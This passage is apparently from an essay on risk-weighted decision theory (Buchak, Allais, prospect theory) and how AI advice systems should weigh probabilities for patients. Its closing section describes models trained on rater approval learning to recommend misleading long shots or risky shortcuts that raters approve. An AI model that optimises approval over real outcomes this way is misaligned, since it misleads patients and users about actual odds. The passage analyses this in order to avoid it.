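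How people weight probabilities also depends on whether they are told the odds or learn them by sampling, and it differs between the laboratory and the racetrack. Because there is no single human distortion to copy, choosing one of these weighting curves requires a reason beyond the fact that people exhibit it.

### Buchak's case for weighing the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers such a reason, but only for some curves. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that expected utility is too strict a standard of rationality. A person has to judge how good and how likely each outcome is, but also how far a chance of something better makes up for the possibility of something worse. According to Buchak, rational people can differ on that last judgment.

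Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, represents the answer by a function $r$. For a gamble that gives a better outcome with probability $p$ and otherwise a worse one, the score is

$$u(\text{worse})+r(p)\,\big[u(\text{better})-u(\text{worse})\big]$$

The person is sure to get at least the worse outcome, and $r(p)$ is the weight given to the chance $p$ of getting the better one. With more outcomes, this becomes Quiggin's rank-dependent formula, which adds each further improvement in the same way, but Buchak uses it to define what a rational person may prefer. If $r(p)=p$, the formula reduces to expected utility.

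Buchak's main examples are people who care especially about what happens if things go badly, an attitude represented by a convex function such as $r(p)=p^2$. If utility is linear, an even chance of 100 or nothing then has a value of 25, because the 1/2 probability of winning gets a weight of only 1/4. A person with this function may value money exactly as an expected-utility maximiser does and still be more cautious.

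A convex function can also produce the usual choices in Allais's original problem. With $r(p)=p^2$ and square-root utility, 100 million francs for certain scores 10. The gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing scores

$$0.99^2\times 10+0.10^2\times(22.36-10)\approx 9.92$$

so the person takes the certain sum. In the second pair, an 11 per cent chance of 100 million scores 0.12 and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million scores 0.22, so they take the larger prize. The 10 per cent chance of the best outcome has a weight of only 0.01 throughout. A defence of Allais's choices therefore need not defend the overweighting of small chances of a large gain.

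The inverse S-shape needs such a defence. It gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, which Buchak's argument can justify, but also to the best ones. Her theory allows this, because it only requires that $r$ be 0 at impossibility, be 1 at certainty and never decrease in between. Someone might sincerely care most about the best and worst outcomes, but that doesn't give us a reason to build the same attitude into a machine. A concern for bad outcomes gives no reason to pursue long shots, and one-sided measures such as conditional value at risk fit that concern better.

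### Objections to Buchak

Defenders of expected utility object that only one outcome of a gamble will occur, so the others should not affect its value. They say that if someone dreads a bad result or would be disappointed by it, that feeling should be counted in the outcome's utility. Buchak replies that a gamble's worst possible outcome and the spread of its outcomes are features of the gamble as a whole, and that a person can care about them without feeling dread. The dispute depends on whether that concern is reasonable, which experiments on people's choices cannot settle.

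Another objection is that a person who is cautious in Buchak's sense may refuse free information. Suppose $r(p)=p^2$ and utility is linear. The person can choose between a certain 80 and a 90 per cent chance of 100, and they take the gamble because it scores 81. They could first take a free, accurate test that is equally likely to raise the chance to 92 per cent or lower it to 88. After a good result the gamble would score about 85, so they would keep it. After a bad result it would score about 77, so they would switch to the certain 80.

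Before the test, that plan amounts to a 46 per cent chance of 100, a 50 per cent chance of 80 and a 4 per cent chance of nothing. Its score is

$$0.96^2\times 80+0.46^2\times 20\approx 78$$

which is less than 81, so the person would rather not know. An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse free information that affects nothing but their own choice. Buchak accepts that refusing it can be rational. In a system that recommends medical tests, however, it would be a serious drawback, and a designer who wants caution would have to check for it.

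### A choice on someone else's behalf

Suppose a system must recommend one of two treatments to a patient. One is certain to add 2 months of good health. The other has a 1 per cent chance of adding 100 months and otherwise does nothing, so it adds 1 month on average. If the value of extra time is proportional to its length, each approach implies a different limit on the certain benefit that the system should give up for the long shot:

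| Weighting | Weight of the 1% chance | Months the long shot is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None (expected utility) | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 1992 curve for gains | 0.055 | 5.5 |
| Racetrack curve | 0.016 | 1.6 |
| Buchak, $r(p)=p^2$ | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Only a system that copied the laboratory curve would recommend the long shot. The function $p^2$ is extremely cautious and makes the long shot worth less than a day of certain benefit. A less cautious function, such as $r(p)=p^{1.2}$, makes it worth 0.4 months.

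Suppose the patient says they prefer the long shot. A system that assumes the patient maximises expected utility will infer that they value the 100 months more than 100 times as much as the 2 months. A system that corrects for the 1992 curve will infer a ratio of only more than 18 (1/0.055). Expected utility favours the certain treatment if the true ratio is 50, as the lengths of time suggest, but favours the long shot if it is 150, perhaps because the patient hopes to see a child grow up. The patient's choice alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the system should ask how much each period would matter if it were certain.

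The patient will live with the result, so their attitude to risk should count for more than that of the developer, the raters who trained the system or the 25 students in the 1992 study. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak argues that someone choosing for another person should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, unless they know that the person's own attitude is different. Here, that favours the 2 months, as does expected utility, though for a different reason.

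Recording a patient's choice is not enough to know their attitude. The system could explain that among 100 such patients, 99 would get nothing from the long shot, and then ask again. A patient who changes their mind had probably misjudged the odds or how much they mattered. If the patient still prefers the long shot, there is a strong case for respecting that decision even if it conflicts with expected utility, because their own health is at stake. This favours learning individual attitudes, as Liu, Liu and Wei propose, but only if people can revise their answers.

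The reasons change when a health service chooses for 10,000 patients. The long shot would help about 100 of them and add about 10,000 months in total, while the certain treatment would add 20,000. The service can be almost sure of those totals, so an individual's taste for long shots is a weak reason to halve the benefit. The service might also reject the long shot because it concentrates the benefit in a few people, but that would be a judgement about fairness between patients rather than probability.

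### Pleasing the rater

A rater who reads about the two treatments may prefer advice to take the one with a 1 per cent chance of success, because that chance feels larger than it is. A model trained on the rater's approval learns to recommend that treatment, but the patient still faces the actual odds. Even when patients rate the advice themselves, how much they approve of it on reading can differ from how much they benefit from following it.

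The objective behind Humanline weights each output by how probable people are assumed to find it. That could make sense for a story or a joke, whose purpose is its effect on the reader. But the benefit of advice about money or health depends on events outside the text, whose probabilities do not change with the reader's perception. A developer can still use the weighting curve to predict which descriptions will mislead people, and train the model to present the odds in a way they understand.

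Misperception is more dangerous when people give a rare harm too little weight. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that rare disasters can surprise people even in an unchanging world, because people misperceive how likely and how harmful some events are. They define such a black swan as an unlikely event that people treat as impossible and whose harm they underestimate. In their model, more data does not remove the error if people interpret it through the same distorted perception, because their estimates only become more accurate about the world as they perceive it. Lee and colleagues therefore want algorithms that correct the perception.

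Their argument fits only part of prospect theory. They assume that people underweight rare losses, but the students in the 1992 experiment overweighted them. Their insurance example also suggests overweighting, since most people in it would pay 15 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. However, Kahneman and Tversky allowed that people may round a very small chance down to zero, and people who learn from a few samples may never see the rare event.

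A shortcut might save 1 dollar each time but carry a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000. It costs 9 dollars on average, but raters who ignore the risk will approve of it. If a system trained on their approval takes the shortcut 1,000 times, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one loss. A more cautious weighting function would not help if it used the raters' probability of zero, because every weighting function gives an impossible event no weight. The developer would first have to estimate the risk from another source.
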